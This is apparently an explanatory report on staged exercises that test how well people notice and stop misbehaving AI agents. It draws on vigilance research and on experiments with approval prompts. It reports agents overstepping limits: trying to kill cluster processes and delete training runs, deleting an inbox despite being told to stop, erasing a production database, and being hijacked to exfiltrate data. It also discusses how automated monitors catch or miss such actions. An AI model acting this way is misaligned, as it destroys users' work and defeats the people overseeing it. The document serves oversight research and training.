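# Rehearsing human oversight of AI agents through simulated incident exercises

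## What an oversight exercise is and what it measures

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Human oversight of agents means having people watch them and stop them when they go wrong. Companies that deploy agents rely on these people, and so do laws such as the European Union's AI Act. An oversight exercise is a staged incident that tests or trains the people responsible for an agent. Somebody arranges for the agent to misbehave, or to seem to, and records what those people do. Nuclear plants, airlines and computer security teams have rehearsed emergencies this way for decades, but the practice is new for AI agents.

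An incident inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example of what an exercise might stage. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs programs). It also queued deletions that would have torn down model training in progress on hundreds of processors. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated monitor flagged the commands before they ran. An exercise could replace the monitor with one engineer who has several agents open in several windows and must catch the commands.

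The engineer has to *notice* the command among hundreds of others. She has to *understand* it, which is hard because killing processes is routine on a cluster, and only someone who knows whose processes these are can tell that this case is different. She has to *decide* that the danger justifies interrupting hours of work. Then she has to *stop* the agent and *check that it stopped*, since halting the process kill may not cancel deletions already in the queue. Finally, she or a colleague has to *recover* whatever went down in the meantime.

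People can do well on the early links and still fail to prevent harm. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, saw the AI assistant OpenClaw mass-deleting messages in her inbox. She understood what was happening and ordered it to stop, but it carried on. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue's explanation was that the agent had lost her instruction to ask first when it condensed its record of the session. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, deleted the production database and its backups with a single call that took nine seconds. That was too fast for someone watching a screen to stop, so the company could only try to recover. It got its data back, but the disruption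 lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

Success requires all six links to hold, so the chance of getting through an incident is p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, where p₁ is the chance of noticing, p₂ is the chance of understanding given that one has noticed, and so on. An engineer who manages each link 90% of the time gets through about 53% of incidents. If one link holds only 20% of the time and the others never fail, the engineer gets through 20% of incidents, and practicing the other five links will not raise that figure. The formula is a little too strict about the last links, because good backups reduce the damage from a slow stop. Backups do not help with a failure that nobody noticed, because nobody knows there is anything to restore.

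### Agents, misbehaviour and overseers

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system made up of a model, the software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions, the environment in which its actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. An overseer who does well in an exercise with a model confined to a test environment has therefore shown rather little about how well they would oversee the same model if it had the password to a production database.

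Misbehaviour is any action by the agent outside its task or permissions, whatever the cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the monitor mentioned above, lists four causes. The agent may be overeager and take initiative beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Outsiders may hijack it with instructions planted in a file or web page. Or the agent may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic notes that overeagerness can be hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, which the user may not have meant to include. Blocking the action is the right response in all four cases, so an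 exercise can stage any of them. Poor work within the task, such as a bug in code the agent was supposed to write, is a related problem, and some of the laboratory evidence on overseers concerns that instead.

An overseer is a person whose job includes noticing misbehaviour and stopping it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overseers from users. When a patient talks to a mental health chatbot, the patient is the user and the staff who monitor the conversation for danger are the overseers. With coding agents, the user is usually also the overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this double role among the reasons oversight goes badly, since the same person must get the job done and watch the agent for misbehaviour.

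*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight, which Ditz and colleagues also adopt. An overseer needs enough knowledge of the system and of what intervening would do, the power to change what the system does, control over their own actions (which fatigue and threats both undermine), and the right intentions. A short exercise can reveal a good deal about knowledge and power, but testing the effects of fatigue requires a realistic shift. Intentions are harder still to test, because people tend to behave well when they know they are being scored.

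### Four forms of oversight

How much each link matters depends on how the overseer works. The most familiar arrangement is approving each action, where the agent pauses before a risky command and waits for a yes or no. The overseer has time to decide, can stop the command with one click, and has nothing to repair after refusing it, so success depends almost entirely on noticing and understanding the problem. Repetition makes both less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The size of the request may matter too. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it submits but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Not all of that gap is due to inattention, since most single actions are harmless and people turn down plans for reasons of taste.

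An overseer can instead watch a running agent and interrupt it. Experienced Claude Code users tend to move toward this approach, letting the agent work for long stretches but interrupting more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This puts the overseer under time pressure, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

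Reviewing an agent's work after it is finished removes the time pressure, but any damage has already happened. Success depends on whether the reviewer notices the error and how much of the damage can be reversed. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that checking outputs alone reliably catches an agent's errors.

In the remaining form of oversight, a person responds to an alarm. An automated monitor detects the problem, and the person has to understand it, decide what to do and act. According to Anthropic, when the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode blocks a suspicious action, the agent looks for another route, and the software brings in a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. That person may have to reconstruct a long session they weren't following.

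Real work mixes these forms. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers oversee coding agents from configuration and planning through ongoing verification. As the number of agents grows, though, the mix shifts towards alarms. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents that worked through nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention, and Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports on a team of 1,000. Nobody approves the actions of a thousand agents one at a time, so an exercise built around approval prompts would reveal little about a company whose staff mostly answer alarms.

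### Types of exercise

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of an imagined incident and uses no live systems. In a simulator exercise, the overseers work on a replica of their own tools and of the system they oversee. A live drill takes place on the real systems, often without warning to the people tested. In a planted test, the organizers insert a known failure into ordinary work to see whether the overseer catches it. In the larger formats, a red team plays the adversary or stages the failure. A control team, made up of the few people who know what is going on, keeps the exercise safe and can halt it.

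Other fields define these exercises slightly differently. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes tabletops in the same way and calls the simulated kind a "functional exercise". Its definition of an exercise excludes anything that uses the actual operational environment, which would rule out live drills and planted tests. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes a drill as a supervised activity that usually checks one specific function within a single organisation, and it need not surprise anyone.

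| Exercise | Notice | Understand | Decide | Stop | Check it stopped | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | no | partly | yes | in words only | in words only | in words only |
| Simulator | yes, but people expect trouble | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the replica includes backups |
| Live drill | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly, since the damage is staged |
| Planted test | yes | partly | yes | rarely | rarely | rarely |

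A tabletop exercise cannot test whether people notice an incident, because the facilitator starts by telling them there is one. It is good at exposing disagreement over who may shut an agent down. A simulator covers the whole chain, but participants know that something will go wrong, which probably makes them look more vigilant than they normally are. Planted tests measure vigilance best because participants don't expect an incident. In one that Anthropic commissioned, participants in a coding study saw a single permission prompt whose text the organisers had replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Nothing ran if they approved it. The test records whether participants refused, but not whether they understood the danger or refused for some other reason. It also ends before anyone has to stop a running agent, so it does not test what Yue needed to do.

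### Testing, training and the object of the test

A simulator session can test people or train them, but it seldom does both well. Hints, pauses and second attempts help people learn, whereas a test requires the overseer to work unaided on a scenario she has not seen, with scoring criteria set in advance. Grance and colleagues separate training, which teaches people their roles and skills, from exercises, and they use the word "test" only for equipment. That restriction is awkward for AI oversight because the overseer's performance is what is in doubt.

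Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the overseer received training and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time and are scored on whether they detect problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are expensive, require expertise in human-subjects research, and may not transfer from one setting to another. Checklists are cheap, but an auditor using one can certify oversight that does not work. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that the availability of a takeover button does not prove that control is effective.

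An oversight exercise should measure the human response, but it is also easy to test the model or the monitor by mistake. Evaluations of a model estimate how often it misbehaves, and evaluations of a software monitor estimate how many dangerous actions it flags. An oversight exercise stages the misbehaviour to keep it fixed, then varies or observes the human response. A safer model does not make its overseer more skilled, and may leave her with less practice. Where a person only answers alarms, the share of dangerous actions stopped is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the person's rate of correct responses. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 dangerous actions and the person acts correctly on nine alarms in ten, together they stop 72. Testing the person on alarms alone would give a score of 90% and leave out the 20 actions the monitor missed. Anthropic's study avoided some of this confusion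 by scoring the participants and the monitor separately on the same commands.

### What to measure

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene, with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using it for a specific task. The paper judges the effectiveness of oversight by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms arising from the system operations", not by whether an overseer is present or how often she intervenes. It distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways to meet this standard: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors and deciding whether to override them, and judging when to rely on it well enough that person and system together can outperform either alone. The third also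 takes into account the harm done by needless interventions.

An exercise measures how well people handle staged failures. It cannot directly measure reduced harm, because a well-run exercise harms nobody. How well its results predict safety in real use depends on how closely the staged failures resemble what agents actually do. Five measures cover most of the oversight process.

The hit rate is the share of failures, real or staged, that the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the overseer wrongly stops. Neither means much without the other, since someone who refuses everything scores 100% on both. Anthropic's figures for its monitor show the trade-off. A fast filter used alone caught 93.4% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second check cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but lowered the hit rate to 83%. The sample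 of dangerous actions was small (52) and excluded failures that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Human overseers face the same trade-off, and where they settle depends partly on prevalence, meaning how often failures occur.

Time to notice runs from the start of the misbehaviour to the first outward sign that the overseer has seen it, such as a question to a colleague or a click on the log. Time to stop runs from that sign to the agent's last unauthorised action. Yue would have received an excellent score if time to stop had ended at the press of the stop button. The sum of the two times is the period during which the agent can do damage, and it should be compared with how fast the agent works. Average times should be reported with the hit rate, because overseers who miss the failure have no recorded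 time to notice and are left out of the average. A team in which half the members respond within a minute and half never respond can therefore report an average of under a minute.

An exercise should score how much the team recovers separately from how long recovery takes. PocketOS, for example, got its data back, but its customers went without service for more than a day.

Asking overseers how they did is a poor substitute for any of these. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with an agent, distinguishes how people perceive their oversight, how they carry it out and how well it works. It found that participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects. It also helps to record what each person could see. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly.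 If the line revealing the problem never appeared on her screen, more training will not help, and the organisation should change the display. If it appeared and she read past it, the cause may be the layout, the workload or her attention, and the exercise has to vary those to find out which.

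## Why people miss rare failures, and how many drills it takes to know

Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to watchkeeping in the early 1960s, explains where an overseer settles in the trade-off between hit rate and false-alarm rate. It distinguishes between her ability to tell failures from harmless actions and how suspicious she must be before she acts.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

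Suppose the engineer watching agents on a cluster reads each command and forms an impression of how suspicious it is, which we can write as a number x. Harmless commands vary, so let their scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the scores of failures follow a curve of the same width with mean d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is her sensitivity. At d′ = 0 she cannot tell failures from harmless commands, and at d′ = 2 the curves overlap, but not by much. Clearer logs or better knowledge of the cluster would raise d′.

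She stops any command that scores above a cut-off k, called the decision criterion. Her hit rate is then Φ(d′ − k) and her false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(k), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Raising k lowers both rates.

The best place for k depends on how common failures are and what each error costs. If p is the prevalence of failures, she should stop a command when

(likelihood of x from a failure) / (likelihood of x from a harmless command) > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

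For these two curves the left side equals exp(d′x − d′²/2). Solving for x gives the best criterion:

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln{[(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]}.

With d′ = 2 and equal costs, the logarithm is zero when half the commands are failures, so k is 1 and she catches 84% of failures. When 1% are failures, k rises to about 3.3 and she catches about 10%, although her eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same. In 10,000 commands with 100 failures, she misses about 90 failures and wrongly stops about 5 harmless commands. If she kept k at 1, she would miss only 16 failures but wrongly stop about 1,570 harmless commands, so she makes far fewer errors in total with the stricter criterion.

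Weighting misses and false alarms equally makes little sense when the failure is a deleted production database. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio exactly offsets the rarity of failures, and the best hit rate returns to 84%.

| Prevalence of failures | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmless actions stopped per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
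| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 44% | 1.6% | 4 |
| 1% | 99 | 84% | 16% | 19 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 98% | 56% | 57 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 10% | 0.05% | 49 |

Telling overseers to be more careful therefore also causes needless interruptions, 19 for every catch in the fourth row. Only higher sensitivity raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm rate at once. At d′ = 3, with that row's prevalence and penalties for error, the rates are 93% and 7%. A high penalty for misses doesn't guarantee vigilance either, because sufficiently rare failures push the criterion back up, as the bottom row shows. The penalties that matter are also the ones the overseer feels, and a needless stop annoys her colleagues today, while a missed failure may never come to light.

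### Experiments with rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, as the theory predicts. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers search cluttered images, somewhat like baggage scans, for as long as they wanted. The observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers required much stronger evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest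 shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff, seriously challenges the usual reading of these results. In the study, 20 people looked for a tool among 3 to 18 everyday objects, over 1,400 trials each. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of targets at 50% prevalence and 31% at 2% prevalence. With it, they missed 4% and 10%, and the difference between those two rates was not statistically significant. Many of the misses therefore happened because people had got used to pressing "absent" and realised a moment too late that they had seen a tool.

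The false-alarm rates in that experiment also let us check the theory. Sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of Φ. For the people who could not correct themselves, the average rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at both prevalences. They could tell tools from other objects equally well in both cases, but said "absent" more readily when tools were rare.

The finding suggests a simple way to prevent some misses when overseeing agents: add a short delay between approval and execution so the overseer can withdraw her approval. The delay would not help with a failure she never recognised. Fleck and Mitroff expected slips to matter little in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so they doubted that rarity explained misses there. Later evidence from a working clinic, discussed below, went against their view.

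Feedback also affects how far people's criterion shifts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some experiments without feedback, the shift disappeared. An overseer of agents seldom learns whether each approval was right, so laboratory figures may exaggerate her shift. But needless stops show up quickly and misses often don't, so the lack of regular feedback can't be relied on to keep her criterion low.

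People are also more likely to miss a rare type of target even when other types appear often. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport scanning. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted 27% of those, against 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An overseer who regularly catches overeager deletions may therefore still miss the first agent hijacked by an outsider.

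### Attention over a long watch

People miss rare signals from the start of a watch, and they miss more as it goes on. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had every reason to care. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. His volunteers watched a clock hand that moved in single steps and occasionally jumped two. There were about 12 double jumps per half hour in a two-hour session, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*. The hand moved once a second, so roughly 0.7% of its movements were double jumps. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 review chapter, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and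 then more slowly. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual decline occurred in the first 15 minutes.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of 75 years of vigilance research, reports Mackworth's finding that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in detection, whereas urging people to pay attention had no effect. It also describes a long dispute over what declines. Reviews in the 1970s mostly blamed a stricter criterion, meaning that people became less willing to report a signal. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, usually fell as well. More recent critics reply that many studies record too few false alarms to estimate sensitivity, and that people may stop looking for part of the watch.

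Inattention is easy to mistake for lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. Suppose the engineer keeps d′ = 2 and k = 1 but watches only half the time. She catches 42% of failures and wrongly stops 8% of harmless commands. An analyst who put those rates into the formula would conclude that her sensitivity had dropped to 1.2 and her criterion had risen to 1.4, although neither changed while she was looking. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% or 50% prevalence and attributed most missed rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shortening shifts will prevent more misses than changing the penalty for them.

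### Complacency and the ironies of automation

Unlike Mackworth's clock, which only ticked, an AI agent does useful work and is nearly always correct. People who have watched it succeed many times check it less, which is called automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. Almost anyone who runs a coding agent has competing tasks, since people delegate work so they can do something else.

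Bainbridge made the underlying argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a process in which little happens, as Mackworth had shown. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the process, and operators lose both while the automation does the work. So the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in operator training. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, citing experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

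Bainbridge thought simulators could maintain skills, but she noted that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. This limit is especially serious for AI agents, because their designers cannot list all the ways the agents might fail.

### When less checking makes sense

Reduced checking isn't always a mistake, because an overseer's time is expensive. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, built a mathematical model of the trade-off. A project runs either under an autonomous agent, which is cheap, or under a human who works with AI help, which is more reliable and costs more. Incidents come in clusters, since an agent that has misread its situation tends to build on the error. In simplified form, the rate of incidents at time t is

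λ(t) = μ + (1 − e) × Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the background rate, each past incident at time tᵢ adds an amount φ that fades with time, and e is the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1. Full effort stops past incidents from causing new ones but does not change the background rate. The penalty for effort grows with its square, so the last increase in effort adds the most to the penalty. The supervisor chooses how hard to check while in charge, and how urgently to hand over or take back control.

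A computer-trained policy for this problem did better than leaving either the human or the agent permanently in charge. In one simulated run, it moved towards human control after a burst of incidents, then checked less and moved towards handing control back to the agent as the burst faded. In runs that began with the agent in charge, the human was in control for 0.9% of the time when incident clustering was half its baseline strength, 46.4% at baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times baseline. The fixed cost of human control had a similarly large effect. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline reduced the human's time in control from 76.0% to 13.7% and increased incidents.

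These numbers come from an invented environment, so they can't be used to decide how many hours a real company should spend. The evidence that errors cluster is stronger, though still exploratory. Yan and colleagues analysed 163 recorded coding-agent sessions and found that a model that accounted for earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that didn't.

The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident in time to respond, but the experiments on rare targets give reason to doubt this. A supervisor who misses most incidents will mistake a cluster of them for a quiet period and relax when incidents are frequent.

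Even so, the model helps in planning drills. If sensible people check more after recent trouble and less when checking takes more time or effort, a drill held shortly after another tests them when they are most watchful. A drill that frees the engineer from her other work makes checking easier than it normally is.

### Why drills overstate the hit rate

The most direct evidence on this comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They added the cases over nine months, slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. No radiologist reported noticing that a case did not belong. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was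 a study.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work but only 12% of the same cancers in the test session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six test readers. A hospital that relied on the test session would have concluded that its radiologists detected 88% of cancers, when they actually detected 70%.

Rarity may not explain the whole gap. False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the test, a difference small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, the rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue during normal work. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than prevalence, but they doubt that motivation was the cause, since real patients should have motivated the radiologists more. A drill designer can leave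 the question open, because the usual drill also changes both prevalence and setting. It packs several failures into an afternoon, and everybody knows that it is a drill.

The gap between drills and ordinary work could be wider for people overseeing agents. The engineer with d′ = 2 and equal costs would catch 84% of failures in a drill where half the commands are staged failures, but only 10% in ordinary work where 1% of commands are failures. The radiologists' criteria moved much less than that, presumably because they consider a missed cancer far worse than a needless recall. A company would have to measure whether its engineers feel the same about a missed failure. Timing adds to the error, since a drill may stage a failure ten minutes into a session, when the overseer is fresh, while a real one may come in the third hour.

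Frequent drills can also change the people they test. The National Academies chapter cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, whatever the later signal rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which summarizes attempts to help people find rare targets, reports that only one of seven methods in one set of experiments worked. That method, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes a gentler version, in which known targets with feedback were scattered through the search. Misses fell, but mostly for the kind of target people had practised on. These results are encouraging for training, but they mean that a team's test score from a month full of drills applies only to that month, and mainly to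 the failures the team rehearsed.

### How many clean drills are enough

Suppose an organisation solves all these problems and its staged failures are just as hard to catch as real ones. It still needs a surprising number of them. If an overseer's true miss rate is m, her chance of catching n staged failures in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

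m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Five drills without a miss are compatible with a miss rate as high as 45%, ten with 26%, and thirty with 9.5%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 drills without a miss, or 473 if the overseer misses one.

The bound means that a person who misses nearly one failure in ten would still have a 5% chance of completing 30 drills without a miss. It does not mean that someone with 30 clean drills probably misses that many, and she may be excellent. Strict tests also fail some good overseers. An overseer who misses only 0.5% of failures, half the rate a 1% standard allows, has a 78% chance of missing at least one in 299 drills.

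All of this assumes that the drills are independent, and repeated drills on the same few people are not. Suppose one overseer in ten never recognises a certain kind of failure and the other nine always do, so the average miss rate is 10%. In this case, drilling 30 people once each is far more informative than drilling three people 100 times each. With three people, the chance of a clean record is 73%, because that is the chance that all three are overseers who always recognise the failure. With 30 people, it is about 4%.

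Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of drills by 1 + (r − 1)ρ, where r is the number of drills per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With 300 drills spread over ten people and ρ = 0.2, the evidence is equivalent to about 44 independent drills, and the upper bound rises from 1% to almost 7%. The organisation can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures, so it has to assume a value or take one from elsewhere. Repeating similar scenarios causes the same problem. After 300 versions of one dangerous deletion, the organisation knows a lot about how people handle that deletion but little about how they would handle a hijacked agent. Each drill can also affect later ones, because people learn from it and warn their colleagues.

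When drills are spread across a team, the result describes the team's average and could hide one person who misses a lot. Certifying each overseer to the 1% standard would take 299 drills per person.

Keeping staged failures rare makes the total even harder to reach. If they make up no more than 1% of what overseers see, 299 of them require 29,900 reviewed actions. At the pace of the mammography study, which planted 50 cancers in nine months, reaching 299 would take about four and a half years. A busy team approving individual commands might reach 299 much sooner, but a team that answers five alarms a month would need five years even if every alarm were staged.

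## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

Since 2025, several research groups and companies have asked people to supervise real or simulated AI agents and planted failures for them to catch. These experiments use commands, code and web pages instead of the cluttered images and clock hands of older research. The participants were mostly volunteers and paid testers working on systems that weren't theirs, so the results apply more to untrained people doing unfamiliar work than to professional overseers.

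### Approving one action at a time

The largest controlled experiment on approvals is a test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. A single planted dangerous command appeared partway through the session, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode, an AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

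The decline looks like the vigilance decrement that Mackworth found, but each tester saw only one dangerous command. The decline therefore comes from comparing different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may include the fastest clickers. The overall rate is also hard to apply elsewhere. These testers would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, whereas a developer protecting her own project has more to lose and knows which commands belong there. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than most real failures.

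Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It reported no false-alarm rate from this experiment for either the testers or the classifier, so part of the gap could arise because the classifier blocks actions more readily than the testers. This effect is probably small, since the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the accuracy figures given earlier.

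People do much better when they know that threats are coming. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over about 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, about 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some did so by blocking nearly everything, and only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time.

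The game's author warns that it is not an academic study. The players chose to take part, and 40,000 is the number of plays, not players. The results are most useful for comparing types of threat under the same conditions. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as reading stored credentials. They did worst on a command that ran a familiar-looking script, which 65% approved even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. A drill that includes only obvious deletions will therefore overstate how well overseers catch less obvious data leaks.

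Sometimes a permission request leaves out what the overseer needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent, which has been hijacked, copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

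Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a plain prompt, people approved 55% of unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the exact command, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. The fourth screen presented the same facts as a single statement of what the action would do, and approvals of unsafe requests fell to 24%. This last improvement is uncertain because the interval around the estimate is consistent with no effect.

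Approvals of harmless requests fell too, from 92% with the plain prompt to 86% with the fourth screen. Putting these rates into the formula from the previous section gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 for the plain prompt and 1.8 for the best screen, while the criterion falls from about 1.4 to 1.1. People with the best screen were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and a little more suspicious. The extra information took time to read, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. An exercise that gives overseers a richer display than they have at work, or more time to read it, will overstate their hit rate.

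People also approve actions because they don't mind them, even when the experimenter counts those actions as failures. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who ruled on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. But one of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would call misbehaviour, and 30 of the 34 allowed it. Without the call, the approval rate is 32%. A drill needs failures that the overseer would also call failures, or its score will combine the failures she missed with the actions she was happy to allow.

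| Experiment | Failures as a share of the actions people judged | Failures caught | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one per session | 14% | not reported |
| scalex.dev | 34% | 66% | up to 59% for a single command |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 39% | 60% | 6% |

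The low prevalence of failures probably explains part of the difference between Anthropic's result and the others. The experiments also used different people, commands and instructions, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to prevalence.

### Watching agents and checking their work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who watch an agent and can interrupt it. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight done by Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Participants watched a recording of the agent, which they could pause or skip. On ten websites, the manipulation failed more often in overseen tasks than in tasks done alone. It failed equally often on four and less often on two. Only about 11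 people saw each website in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

Much of the avoidance was due to the agent. Without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The overseer's judgement mattered most on those five websites, where avoidance rates ranged from 25% to 82%.

Participants often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trick they had not identified. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Stopping first and working out the reason later is a good habit in an overseer, but participants in this study faced no penalty for stopping.

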